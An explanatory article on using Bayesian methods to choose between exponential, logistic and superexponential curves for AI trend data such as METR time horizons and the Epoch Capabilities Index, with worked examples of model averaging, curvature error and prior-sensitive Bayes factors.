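# Choosing between exponential, logistic and superexponential trends with Bayesian methods

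## What do exponential, logistic and superexponential trends look like in AI data?

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are made by fitting a curve to past values of some quantity, such as the computing power that developers spend on training, and extending the curve into the future. In most of the series below, each AI system (a language model or agent such as OpenAI's GPT-5) contributes one data point. Analysts choose among three families of curve. An exponential trend grows at a constant percentage rate, a logistic trend slows and levels off at a ceiling, and a superexponential trend grows at a rising percentage rate. Because the series are short and noisy, curves from all three families often fit the points about equally well. Analysts can use Bayesian statistics to state, as probabilities, how strongly the data favour one curve over another, and to combine the curves' forecasts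 when the data don't clearly favour one.

### Growth rates and formulas

Exponential, logistic and superexponential trends differ in their proportional growth rate, which is the increase per year divided by the current value, or (dy/dt)/y for a quantity y at time t.

In an exponential trend, the relative growth rate is a constant r, and y = y₀e^(rt), where y₀ is the starting value. Taking logarithms to base 2 turns the curve into a straight line, log₂ y = a + bt. The slope b is the number of doublings per year, and 1/b is the doubling time.

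A logistic trend follows y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), where K is the ceiling and t₀ is the date when y reaches K/2. The proportional growth rate equals r(1 − y/K), so it starts close to r and falls towards zero as y approaches K.

Analysts use two main formulas for superexponential trends. The milder one adds a squared term to the straight line, log₂ y = a + bt + ct², with a positive curvature c. Growth is then b + 2ct doublings per year, which rises steadily but stays finite at every date. The other is the hyperbolic trend, which solves dy/dt = ry^p for a growth exponent p above 1; setting p = 1 gives the exponential. In the hyperbolic trend, the growth rate rises with y, and the solution y = y₀(1 − t/T)^(−1/(p − 1)) reaches infinity at a finite date T, the singularity date.

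The table shows one example of each. All four start at 1 and at first double about once a year. Each cell gives the value and, after the slash, its base-2 logarithm, which is the number of doublings since the start.

| Year | Exponential | Logistic (ceiling 33) | Quadratic in the log (c = 0.1) | Hyperbolic (p = 1.2, T = 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 1 | 2 / 1.0 | 1.9 / 1.0 | 2.1 / 1.1 | 2.2 / 1.1 |
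| 2 | 4 / 2.0 | 3.7 / 1.9 | 5.3 / 2.4 | 5.4 / 2.4 |
| 3 | 8 / 3.0 | 6.6 / 2.7 | 14.9 / 3.9 | 16.4 / 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 / 4.0 | 11 / 3.5 | 48.5 / 5.6 | 69 / 6.1 |
| 5 | 32 / 5.0 | 16.5 / 4.0 | 181 / 7.5 | 525 / 9.0 |
| 6 | 64 / 6.0 | 22 / 4.5 | 776 / 9.6 | 16,807 / 14.0 |

On a linear axis, the exponential, quadratic and hyperbolic columns all curve upward in the same way, and hardly anyone could tell them apart by eye. The logistic column makes an S, steepest at half its ceiling. A logarithmic axis separates the four better. The exponential is straight, the logistic bends down from the beginning, the quadratic bends gently up, and the hyperbolic turns towards the vertical as year 7 approaches. Even on a logarithmic axis, the four curves are still within a sixth of a doubling of one another after one year, which is less than the measurement error in most AI data.

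### Three kinds of AI series

The oldest of these series is training compute. Each data point is the estimated number of arithmetic operations that a developer used to train one AI system. For a language model, analysts commonly multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of text fragments in the training data, or they estimate compute from the number of chips and how long they ran. Developers of leading systems now seldom publish these inputs, so an estimate can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, which is one to one and a half doublings. These errors are small compared with the whole series, which covers many doublings. If compute quadruples every year, an error of a factor of two equals six months of growth. Databases hold hundreds of systems, but usually only dozens count as frontier points, depending on the rule (for example, the largest run so far or the ten largest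 at each date).

Capability scores come in two forms. The plain one is the share of questions that an AI system answers correctly on a benchmark, a standard test with a range from 0 to 100%. Developers tend to exhaust a benchmark within one to three years, so Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its formula is

performance(m, b) = σ(α_b [C_m − D_b]),

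where C_m is the capability of AI system m, D_b the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b a slope that reflects how widely the benchmark's problems range in difficulty. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Epoch AI estimates all the C, D and α values together from the table of scores.

Epoch AI counts 23 frontier systems in its data of 1 September 2026, meaning systems that had the highest ECI of their kind on release. Ten are ordinary language models from GPT-4 onwards, and 13 are "reasoning" models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. The 90% intervals for the reasoning models are mostly three to six points wide. The frontier rises 14 points a year, so an interval of that width covers roughly three to five months of progress. GPT-4's interval is wider, from 121 to 130.

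METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, compiles the third series. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and has AI systems attempt the same tasks, six runs to a task. For each AI system it then fits the probability of success p against the human time t:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t.

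The 50% time horizon is 2^(α/β), the task length at which p falls to one half. The fitted curve is S-shaped, but its horizontal axis is task length for one AI system, not date as in a logistic trend.

Each horizon therefore condenses more than a thousand runs into one number, with several sources of error. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) uses METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, only some of which held the record when they were released. About four people typically attempted each task, and for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timing and relied on an expert's value. Difficulty also depends on much more than task length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, a GPT-5 agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

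METR's time horizon measurements are least reliable at the top of their range. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 in January, but the enlarged suite was already "nearly saturated" by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR warns against relying on any measurement above 16 hours on that suite. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks, and some capabilities continued to grow exponentially.

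### Why a shape belongs to a scale

The same AI systems can follow a linear trend on one measure and an exponential trend on another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, has one of 719 minutes, about 2.5 times as long. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are 150 and 155. Epoch AI describes frontier progress on the ECI since September 2024 as linear, while METR's time horizons have grown exponentially over the same period.

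Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the two charts are essentially the same chart with a transformed vertical axis. He found that the logarithm of the horizon is roughly a linear function of the raw share of METR's tasks that an AI system completes, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about six percentage points. The log horizon also tracks the ECI fairly well. If the ECI is a constant plus a multiple of the log horizon, a straight line in the ECI corresponds to an exponential trend in horizons, and an upward bend in the ECI corresponds to a superexponential one.

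Analysts should therefore test the ECI for bends using its raw scores, not their logarithms. The index's zero is arbitrary, so its percentage growth depends on the choice of scale. A steady gain of 14 points a year is 10% growth at an index value of 137 and under 9% at 162, which might look like a slowdown. Lewis points out that Epoch AI originally gave GPT-5 a score of 2.7; it now gives the same model 150.

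Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so they level off even if capability keeps rising. Suppose capability C rises by a steady v points a year. Substituting C = C₀ + vt into Epoch AI's formula gives a score of σ(α[C₀ + vt − D]), which is exactly a logistic trend with growth rate αv and a ceiling of 100%. Scores on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, show this flattening. In an earlier edition of the index, Epoch AI lists an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at an ECI of 134 and a score of 9%, OpenAI's o1 at 141 and 73%, and GPT-5 at 150 and 91%. The first 7-point rise in ECI came with a gain of 64 percentage points on the benchmark, and the next 9-point rise came with a gain of 18. A logistic fit to such scores can estimate when models will max out the benchmark, but it is not evidence that capability is slowing.

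The shape of a trend also depends on which systems and tasks the series includes. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, claims that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real internal research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. Both claims are compatible with a straight ECI frontier because they concern different quantities.

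### Does capability have a natural axis?

Lewis argues that none of these scales measures capability itself, so this is more than a technicality. Saying that progress is accelerating requires an interval scale, on which one unit always means the same amount, as with degrees Celsius. Saying that it is exponential also requires a true zero, as on the Kelvin scale. A test score is only loosely linked to the trait the test measures, and that trait is only loosely linked to capability in the ordinary sense. Loose links are good enough for ranking, since a higher mark in mathematics usually indicates a better mathematician, but they are far from sufficient for measuring how much better. A pupil who gets six marks out of ten is not necessarily 50% better at mathematics than one who gets four.

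Lewis traces the problem with the ECI to σ, the function that converts gaps in capability into scores. Epoch AI chose σ by convention, and that choice determines the size of each interval. A clipped straight line fits the benchmark data just as well, explaining 86.8% of the variance against 86.4% for σ. Lewis concedes that switching to it would leave the broad picture much the same. He is more worried that people design benchmarks to separate the AI systems of the day, so the measure changes along with the systems. He suspects this explains part of the speed-up that several indices show in 2024, though he calls his evidence far from conclusive.

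Lewis argues that human working time itself rises exponentially with task difficulty, so time horizons may not be a safer scale, even though minutes have a true zero and meaningful ratios. Psychometric studies find that completion times are roughly lognormal and that a less able person takes some constant multiple of an abler person's time. If so, an AI system whose ability rises in equal steps will show an exponentially rising horizon, and the exponential will come from how long people take on tasks. He also objects to reading horizons as amounts of capability. The horizon grew by 426 minutes from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, more than the 293 minutes Opus 4.5 had reached, so on that reading one version update added more capability than the entire earlier history of computing. On the 80% horizon the same step is only about 40% as large as everything before it, but in any exponential the latest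 doubling adds as much as all previous growth.

Time horizons can be defended in several ways, and Lewis accepts some of these defences. The link between horizon and score is an empirical finding that doesn't follow from the definition of a horizon, and similar patterns appear in other domains. Employers also pay for labour by the hour, so a system that handles tasks twice as long may be worth about twice as much, even if it isn't twice as intelligent. Lewis objects that measured effects on productivity track horizons only loosely. Horizons rose from about one hour to about five in 2025 and 2026, while METR's studies of programmers estimated productivity changes anywhere from −20% to +20%. The best defence is probably that minutes are the right unit for forecasting when AI systems will complete month-long software tasks, because that is a forecast of the horizon itself. The objection still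 applies if the forecaster treats one month as the threshold for some larger event, because the conclusion then depends on the choice of threshold.

Nguyen and Fithian defend anchoring ability in human time, which makes the measure interpretable in a way that the ECI is not. They also note that METR's fits don't use release dates, so the method does not build in exponential growth. But when they replaced the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the log of human time with a flexible curve, the model predicted held-out results better. Their curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier for an AI system than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are factors of ten. If frontier AI improved at a steady pace, it would pass through the flat stretch quickly, which would look like a burst of acceleration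 on METR's chart.

A distortion in the measured task times can change the shape of a trend only if it varies with task length. Lewis reports that METR's own engineers completed tasks drawn from their codebase about ten times as fast as the outsiders METR had hired to set the times. Timing faster people would divide every horizon by roughly the same factor, which would shift the whole line down on a log axis without changing the doubling time or the curvature.

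### Prior, likelihood, posterior and prediction

The basic Bayesian calculation is short once the analyst has chosen a scale. Suppose five invented AI systems, released a year apart, have horizons of 4, 11, 16, 45 and 91 minutes. In doublings above one minute, these are z = 2.0, 3.5, 4.0, 5.5 and 6.5. Time t, measured in years from the middle system's release, runs from −2 to 2. The assumed model is a straight line with random scatter, z = a + bt + noise, where the noise has a standard deviation of half a doubling.

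The prior is the probability distribution that the analyst assigns to a and b before looking at the data. Say that the analyst has no view about the level a but expects a slope of around 2 doublings a year, give or take 0.5. The likelihood is the probability of the observed points under a given line; it is highest for lines that pass close to all five, and here it peaks at a slope of 1.1 with a standard error of 0.16. Bayes' theorem multiplies the two:

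posterior(a, b) ∝ likelihood(data | a, b) × prior(a, b).

The posterior is the distribution the analyst should hold after seeing the data. When the distributions are bell-shaped, the posterior mean of the slope is an average of the prior mean and the estimate from the data, each weighted by its precision, which is one over its variance. The prior has a precision of 1/0.5² = 4 and the data have a precision of 40. The posterior mean is therefore (4 × 2 + 40 × 1.1)/44 = 1.18 doublings a year, with a standard deviation of 0.15. Five noisy points almost override a confident but mistaken prior because a straight line has so few parameters to estimate.

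Forecasts come from the posterior predictive distribution, which gives the probability of a future observation, averaged over all the lines in the posterior. Two years after the last system, at t = 4, its centre is 4.3 + 1.18 × 4 = 9.0 doublings, or 8.7 hours. Its variance is the sum of three parts: 0.05 for the level, 0.36 for the slope and 0.25 for the scatter of a new system around the line. The slope's part includes a factor of 4² because the effect of an error in slope grows in proportion to t. The 90% interval runs from 3.4 to 22 hours.

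Epoch AI forecasts ECI in a similar way but without a prior. It refits the line to 500 resampled versions of the index and adds the scatter of systems around each line. This gives a forecast ECI of 170 for the start of 2027, with a 90% interval from 166 to 176. The intervals in both calculations allow for error in the slope and for a system that falls unusually far from the line, but they assume that the trend stays straight.

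## Why does the choice of curve dominate a long-range forecast?

An analyst who isn't sure that a trend will stay straight faces two kinds of uncertainty. One, which the intervals above already include, would remain even if she knew the right curve. The other is the disagreement between the candidate curves. The law of total variance adds the two. If curve i has probability πᵢ and its forecast has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², then

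total variance = Σ πᵢσᵢ² + Σ πᵢ(μᵢ − μ̄)²,

where μ̄ = Σ πᵢμᵢ is the average forecast. The first sum is the variance within curves and the second is the variance between them. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, recommends reporting both, because an analyst who picks the best-fitting curve and treats it as correct sets the second sum to zero.

### Three curves through the same points

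Suppose 14 AI systems appear at even intervals over 2.5 years, with a scatter of half a doubling around the trend. Three curves fit them about equally well: an exponential with two doublings a year, which is a straight line on a log scale; a quadratic that adds a curvature of 0.2 to that line; and a logistic that will reach half its ceiling a year after the last system. Over the 2.5 years, the quadratic stays within about 0.2 doublings of the straight line and the logistic within 0.1. In the table, each curve has equal probability and, for simplicity, the straight line's variance. Forecasts are in doublings above the line's value at the last system.

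| Years past the last system | Exponential | Quadratic | Logistic | Variance within curves | Variance between curves | Between-curve share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 4% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 49% |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 0.63 | 2.6 | 81% |
| 5 | 10.0 | 17.7 | 2.3 | 1.6 | 39 | 96% |

After five years, the exponential curve forecasts growth by a factor of about 1,000, the superexponential about 200,000 and the logistic about 5. Even if strong evidence puts 80% probability on the exponential and 10% on each of the others, disagreement between the curves makes up 88% of the variance in the five-year forecast.

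Draper found a similar pattern in forecasts of the oil price. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University ran ten econometric models under 12 scenarios, each a set of assumptions about supply, demand and growth. Under the Forum's reference scenario the models averaged about $39 a barrel for 1986, and the spread among them implied a 90% interval of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. When Draper weighted all 12 scenarios and added a forecast error for each combination, the variance was 895, with 354 from the scenarios, 363 from the models and 178 from forecast error. He had to choose the size of the forecast error himself, so the shares are only indicative. His 90% interval, $20 to $92, still excluded the actual price. Averaging over more candidates brought the interval closer to that price, but it can't guarantee that the truth is among them.

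The between-curve share is sometimes smaller. Draper also reanalysed the risk to the space shuttle Challenger, which launched at 31°F when no earlier flight had launched below 53°F. Five curves for the chance of damage to a joint's seal nearly coincided over the observed temperatures, yet at 31°F their average estimates ranged from 54% to 97%. Disagreement between curves still accounted for only about 30% of the variance. Each curve was itself very uncertain at that temperature, and the curves had limited room to separate because a probability can't exceed 1, a limit that doesn't apply to a quantity that doubles every few months.

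An interval from a single curve can look precise but miss nearly all of this uncertainty. During the 2014 Ebola epidemic, Chowell, Simonsen and colleagues (2014), in *Is West Africa Approaching a Catastrophic Phase*, fitted a logistic to 26 daily case counts from Liberia. They forecast a final total of about 5,000 cases, roughly 0.1% of the population, with a 95% interval from 4,574 to 5,445. Another group's transmission model, which assumed that growth was still exponential, projected that 27% of the capital's population would be infected. Reports up to late October favoured the logistic, but its interval of plus or minus 9% did not reflect the possibility of continued exponential growth, for which the forecast was hundreds of times higher as a share of population.

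### How an error in curvature grows

The three curves above were arbitrary choices. A more systematic way to see the problem is to let the data estimate the curvature and ask how large the error is. Write u for time measured from the middle of the record, so that u runs from −T/2 to T/2. The least-squares slope is Σuᵢzᵢ / Σuᵢ², where zᵢ is the value for system i in doublings. Each zᵢ carries independent noise of variance s², which gives the slope a variance of s²/Σuᵢ². For n points spread evenly over T, the average of u² is T²/12, so Σuᵢ² is about nT²/12 and

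SE(slope) = √(12s² / (nT²)) = √(12 × 0.25 / (14 × 6.25)) ≈ 0.19 doublings per year.

The curvature takes the same steps with w = u² − T²/12 in place of u. Subtracting the average of u² keeps the curvature estimate from mixing with the level, and the symmetry of the dates keeps it from mixing with the slope. The average of w² is the average of u⁴ minus the square of the average of u², which is T⁴/80 − T⁴/144 = T⁴/180. Hence

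SE(curvature) = √(180s² / (nT⁴)) = √(180 × 0.25 / (14 × 39.1)) ≈ 0.29 doublings per year squared.

Five years past the last point, u is 6.25. Changing the slope by one standard error moves the forecast by 0.19 × 6.25, about 1.2 doublings or a factor of 2.2. Changing the curvature by one standard error moves it by 0.29 × (6.25² − 0.5), about 11 doublings or a factor near 2,000. One year past the last point, u is 2.25, and the same change in slope moves the forecast by 0.4 doublings (a factor of 1.3), while the same change in curvature moves it by 1.3 doublings (a factor of 2.5). The effect of the slope error grows in proportion to u, but the effect of the curvature error grows with u², so the variance it adds grows with u⁴.

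Both formulas are approximations for many points. Physicists have the exact ones because they face the same problem when they reconstruct a charged particle's path from a row of detectors and calculate its momentum from how much the path bends in a magnetic field. *An extension of the Gluckstern formulas for multiple scattering* (Drasal and Riegler, 2018) gives formulas for evenly spaced detectors, which put the standard errors here at 0.17 for the slope and 0.25 for the curvature. After five years, the fitted line is uncertain by 1.1 doublings and the fitted parabola by 9.7. At the edge of the data, the parabola's error is only about 1.5 times the line's when there are many points. A good fit up to the last system is therefore weak evidence that the curvature is known well enough for a forecast.

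Nobody would publish a forecast with an error of 11 doublings. If the curvature were one standard error below zero, the frontier would peak and fall back below its present level, which most people would rule out. But the straight line's error of about one doubling also depends on more than the data, because it assumes that the curvature is exactly zero. In Bayesian terms, that assumption is a prior of zero width.

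### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

A logistic ceiling is hard to estimate for a more basic reason than noise. In y = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀))), the exponential in the denominator is much larger than 1 at dates well before the midpoint t₀, which is also the inflection point. Dropping the 1 leaves

y ≈ K e^(r(t − t₀)) = (K e^(−rt₀)) e^(rt).

Far below its ceiling K, a logistic curve with growth rate r and midpoint t₀ is approximately the exponential K e^(r(t − t₀)). Early data can therefore determine r and the combination K e^(−rt₀), but not K and t₀ separately. At two doublings a year, a ceiling about 1,000 times higher with a midpoint five years later produces the same early curve. The logistic falls below the exponential by −log₂(1 − y/K) doublings, which is 0.01 at 1% of the ceiling, 0.15 at 10% and 1 at the midpoint. Scatter of half a doubling hides the shortfall at 1% and 10%, and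 a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the data can match much of the later shortfall with a lower slope.

Three noise-free points from a true logistic are enough to calculate its ceiling. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, point out that real growth need not slow the way the logistic assumes. They construct an S-shaped curve that is exactly exponential until it reaches half its ceiling. Even infinitely many noise-free observations below that level would not be enough to calculate the ceiling. If an analyst fits a logistic to such data and gets a precise ceiling, the precision comes from the formula she chose.

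Sandberg and colleagues also describe a bias in which estimates of the ceiling made before the midpoint tend to drift towards twice the current level, which puts the estimated midpoint close to the present. They recommend treating such an estimate as a lower bound on the true ceiling, or as an upper bound if there is reason to think the braking is already strong while the quantity is still small. Chowell and colleagues saw the drift in their Ebola fits for Sierra Leone and Guinea, where the forecast total kept rising as they added data. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fits a logistic curve to METR's horizons and puts the midpoint in June 2025, within six months of the newest system in its data, whereas METR's own logistic fit had put it far in the future.

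### Forecasting the turning point of an epidemic

Epidemics make a good test because they start exponentially and their turning point is soon known. In *Predictability*, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020) tested a forecast of this kind on Spain's first wave of COVID-19. In their equations, people enter confinement at one rate and leave it at another. Confinement always bends the curve of active cases downwards. Cases then peak and decline if few enough people leave, but return to exponential growth at a slower rate if too many do. The two outcomes look much alike during the bend.

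A Bayesian fit to Spain's data from 1 to 29 March 2020 matched the past well and gave only a 26% chance that cases would peak under the measures then in force. The 95% interval ran from a flattening epidemic to continued exponential growth. Cases peaked around 18 April, but Spain had tightened its lockdown on 30 March, so the peak doesn't show that the 26% was wrong.

Castro and colleagues provide cleaner evidence by generating a complete, noise-free epidemic from their own equations, with rates that imply a doubling time of under two days at first and about a month in the long run. The fit to the growth phase gave only a 3% chance that confinement would stop the spread, which was largely right, but the possible paths still diverged widely. Adding more days of data didn't always narrow the range. They also note that a logistic can't represent growth that slows without stopping. An analyst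 who chooses a logistic because growth has begun to slow is therefore assuming that the series will level off.

Keeling and Dyson (2024), in *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1*, obtained a similar result with simulated outbreaks that peaked on day 50. They could reliably recover only the growth rate from the first 40 days of hospital admissions. Later data still couldn't separate the share of people who could catch the disease from the share of infections that led to hospital, and determined only their product. This ambiguity matters less than the one in a logistic, because the height of the admissions peak depends on that product. Early data in a logistic determine only a combination of K and t₀, so the final level remains uncertain.

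### What would narrow the gap

The formula for the curvature lets us compare the remedies. Suppose that outside information, such as a theory of what drives the trend, supports a prior for the curvature centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. Adding precisions as before reduces the standard error from 0.29 to 0.094 and the five-year effect from 11 doublings to 3.6. The table shows what data would give the same precision without this prior.

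| Remedy | Now | Needed |
|---|---|---|
| More systems in the same 2.5 years | 14 systems | 129 systems |
| Less scatter around the trend | 0.5 doublings | 0.16 doublings |
| A longer record, with systems arriving at the same rate | 2.5 years | 3.9 years |

A longer record is the easiest of the three options because the standard error falls with the square of T and falls further as new systems arrive. Doubling the record to five years and 28 systems cuts the standard error to 0.05. *Forecasting the 2001 Foot-and-Mouth Disease Epidemic in the UK* shows the same gain. With ten days of data, the growth exponent p could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1, so growth could have been exponential (p = 1) or much slower. With 20 to 30 days, the estimate settled near 0.6 and the interval excluded 1. Waiting also brings the target date closer. Once the invented record is five years long, the original target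 date is 2.5 years away instead of five, and one standard error of curvature moves its forecast by 1.2 doublings. The calculation assumes that one curve describes the whole record, which becomes less certain as the record gets longer.

The other two remedies reach their limits sooner. Extra systems add less information if they share errors, as systems from the same developer may. Better measurement helps. Keeling and Dyson could forecast the peak earlier in simulated populations of at least one million than in populations of 100,000, where chance played a larger part. But for the scatter to be 0.16 doublings, systems would have to lie within about 12% of the trend, and more careful testing can't remove real differences between them.

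Outside information helps most where the data are weakest. The same prior width of 0.1 would reduce the slope's five-year effect by only 0.6 doublings, compared with more than seven for the curvature. Sandberg and colleagues supplied the growth rate when fitting a logistic curve whose true ceiling was 1. Over 500 repetitions with five noisy early points each, this moved the average estimate of the ceiling from 0.88 to 1.04. The gain is doubtful because the reported standard deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.19 and their prior for the ceiling, uniform from 0 to 2, was already centred on the true value. The growth rate is also the parameter that early data reveal best.

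Knowing the ceiling itself would help far more, since it leaves only the growth rate and the midpoint to estimate. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, but a time horizon has no known ceiling, so any bound on its long-run path has to come from an argument about what drives AI progress.

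## How does a Bayes factor compare curves, and how much depends on the priors?

The invented record of 14 systems is too short to estimate the curvature precisely, but it may still make one curve more probable than another. The Bayes factor measures this by comparing the probability of the data under each curve.

### Averaging the fit over the prior

A quadratic with unknown curvature is really a family of curves, one for each value the curvature could take. The best member of the family always fits at least as well as a straight line, so the best fit alone can't decide between them. The marginal likelihood is the average fit of the whole family, weighted by the prior:

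p(y | M) = ∫ p(y | θ, M) p(θ | M) dθ,

where y stands for the data, M for the curve and θ for its parameters.

Suppose the estimated curvature is 0.58, two standard errors from zero. If we set the likelihood at that estimate to 1, it is 0.14 at a curvature of zero (the exponential), 0.96 at 0.5, 0.35 at 1 and nearly zero at −0.5 and −1. An analyst who gives these five curvatures equal prior probability gets an average likelihood of 0.29 for the quadratic, about twice the exponential's 0.14. If she instead spreads the probability equally over 21 curvatures from −5 to 5, in steps of 0.5, the average falls to 0.07, half the exponential's value. The curvature of 0.5 still fits well, but it has only 1/21 of the prior, and most of the other values fit very poorly. Averaging over the prior therefore penalizes a flexible curve for spreading its predictions, without an explicit penalty for extra parameters.

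### From Bayes factor to probability

The Bayes factor is the ratio of two marginal likelihoods. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, give the rule for using it:

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

If the Bayes factor for the exponential against the quadratic is 0.5, an analyst who started with even odds ends with a 33% probability for the exponential. One who started at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, ends at 67%. With three or more curves, the analyst multiplies each curve's marginal likelihood by its prior probability and divides by the sum of these products. The curves need not be special cases of one another. Kass and Raftery, for example, compare a constant rate of high-ozone episodes in Houston with a gradual decline and an abrupt drop. They knew of no conventional test of the gradual decline against the abrupt drop.

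This calculation uses two kinds of prior. A reader who disagrees with the prior odds can replace them and keep the published Bayes factor, but a reader who disagrees with the prior on the curvature has to recalculate the Bayes factor, because that prior is inside the integral.

Statisticians often give Bayes factors labels such as "strong", but the boundaries between labels are conventions. Harold Jeffreys, who developed the method in the 1930s, considered a factor below 3 not worth more than a bare mention and one above 100 decisive. According to StatLect's *Jeffreys scale*, Kass and Raftery later removed a category and raised the thresholds, so a factor of 15 is "strong" for Jeffreys but only "positive" for them. Robert (2013), in *On the Jeffreys-Lindley's paradox*, calls Jeffreys' scale "highly formal" and considers calibration the central difficulty in using Bayes factors for decisions.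 The same factor of 15 raises a prior probability of 50% to 94%, but one of 1% only to 13%.

### A straight line against a quadratic

The exponential is the quadratic with c = 0, which allows a shortcut called the Savage-Dickey ratio. The Bayes factor for the exponential is

BF = (posterior density of c at zero) / (prior density of c at zero),

with both densities taken from the quadratic. If the data make a curvature of zero more plausible than it was before, the ratio is above 1. The shortcut requires, as *Bayesian Methods in Cosmology* (2017) explains, that the prior on the shared parameters be the same for both curves and separate from the prior on c. Measuring time from the middle of the record makes this easier to defend, because the slope then means the average growth rate in both curves.

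Bartoš and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A general approximation to nested Bayes factors with informed priors*, derive a formula that needs only an estimate and its standard error (SE). For a normal prior centred on zero with standard deviation τ, and an estimate z standard errors from zero, it becomes

BF ≈ √(1 + τ²/SE²) × exp(−(z²/2) × τ²/(τ² + SE²)).

The square root penalizes a wide prior, and the exponential term reflects how badly a curvature of zero fits. In a psychology example, the formula gave a Bayes factor of 11.5 where exact integration gave 11.6. The formula is less reliable in small samples, so with 14 systems the second digit of the Bayes factor is not very reliable. The table applies the formula to an estimate of 0.58 with a standard error of 0.29.

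| Prior standard deviation of c | Prior density at zero | Posterior density at zero | Bayes factor for the exponential | Probability of the exponential, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.330 | 0.680 | 0.51 | 34% |
| 1 | 0.399 | 0.226 | 0.57 | 36% |
| 3 | 0.133 | 0.191 | 1.4 | 59% |
| 10 | 0.040 | 0.187 | 4.7 | 82% |

The same data favour the quadratic by two to one in the top row and the exponential by almost five to one in the bottom row. Yet the estimated curvature hardly changes between the second row and the bottom row, from 0.54 ± 0.28 to 0.58 ± 0.29. The choice of prior can therefore reverse the comparison even when it makes no practical difference to the estimate.

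### The Jeffreys-Lindley effect

Once τ is much larger than the standard error, the exponential term in the formula stays close to e^(−z²/2), here 0.14, while the square root keeps growing in proportion to τ. Each tenfold widening of the prior then multiplies the Bayes factor for the simpler curve by ten, whatever the estimate is. This is one form of the Jeffreys-Lindley effect. With a prior standard deviation of 41, the exponential curve would have a posterior probability of 95%, although a conventional significance test would reject it at the 5% level. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2017) warns that this can happen unnoticed, because a prior of width 10 already looks flat when the estimate is between −1 and 1.

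Robert shows that the same formula also covers a growing sample whose estimate stays a fixed number of standard errors from zero. At 1.96 standard errors and 16,818 observations, the test rejects the simpler hypothesis at the 5% level, while a Bayesian who began with even odds gives that hypothesis a 95% probability. Dennis Lindley published this version in 1957. Some works, including *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference* (2025), discuss Lindley's paradox separately from Bartlett's paradox, the usual name for the effect of prior width. With a few dozen AI systems, prior width is the bigger concern.

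Robert doesn't consider the result paradoxical, because an analyst who has no idea what the curvature would be if it weren't zero has no definite alternative to compare with the exponential. *On the Mathematics of the Jeffreys-Lindley Paradox* (Villa and Walker, 2015) also treats the effect as simple mathematics and dismisses the philosophical arguments about it. In either view, an extremely wide prior decides the comparison in favor of the exponential before the data arrive, so it isn't neutral.

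More data reduce the problem if the trend is curved. Suppose the record grows to five years and 28 systems, which cuts the standard error to 0.05, and the estimate is now 0.2. The Bayes factor then favours the quadratic by about 400 to 1 under a prior standard deviation of 0.3 and by 15 to 1 under one of 10. The prior still changes the strength of the evidence by a factor of 26, but the evidence now favours the quadratic under both priors.

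### Setting the prior on growth rates

A prior on c is easier to judge by the growth rates it implies, because few people have an opinion about doublings per year squared. In the quadratic, the growth rate, measured in doublings per year, changes by 2c each year. Suppose that growth is now two doublings a year and an analyst is 90% sure that it will be between one and three in a year's time. Then 2c lies between −1 and 1 with 90% probability, so c has a standard deviation of 0.3. By the same calculation, a standard deviation of 10 implies a 90% range for next year's growth rate of −31 to 35 doublings a year, where the upper end means doubling about every ten days. Almost nobody would defend that prior, so the Bayes factor of 4.7 it produces deserves little weight.

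Reasonable people will still choose different widths. Kass and Raftery and *Statistical methods for linguistic research* (2016) therefore recommend a sensitivity analysis, and the clearest form is a plot of the Bayes factor against the prior's width. Here the plot would start at 1, because a width of zero forces the curvature to zero and makes the quadratic an exponential. It would fall to 0.45 at a width of 0.5, return to 1 at about 2 and then rise without limit. For widths between 0.1 and 1, which cover most defensible opinions, the Bayes factor stays between 0.45 and 0.86. The data favour the quadratic, but by at most 2.2 to 1, which is too weak to matter much on either verbal scale.

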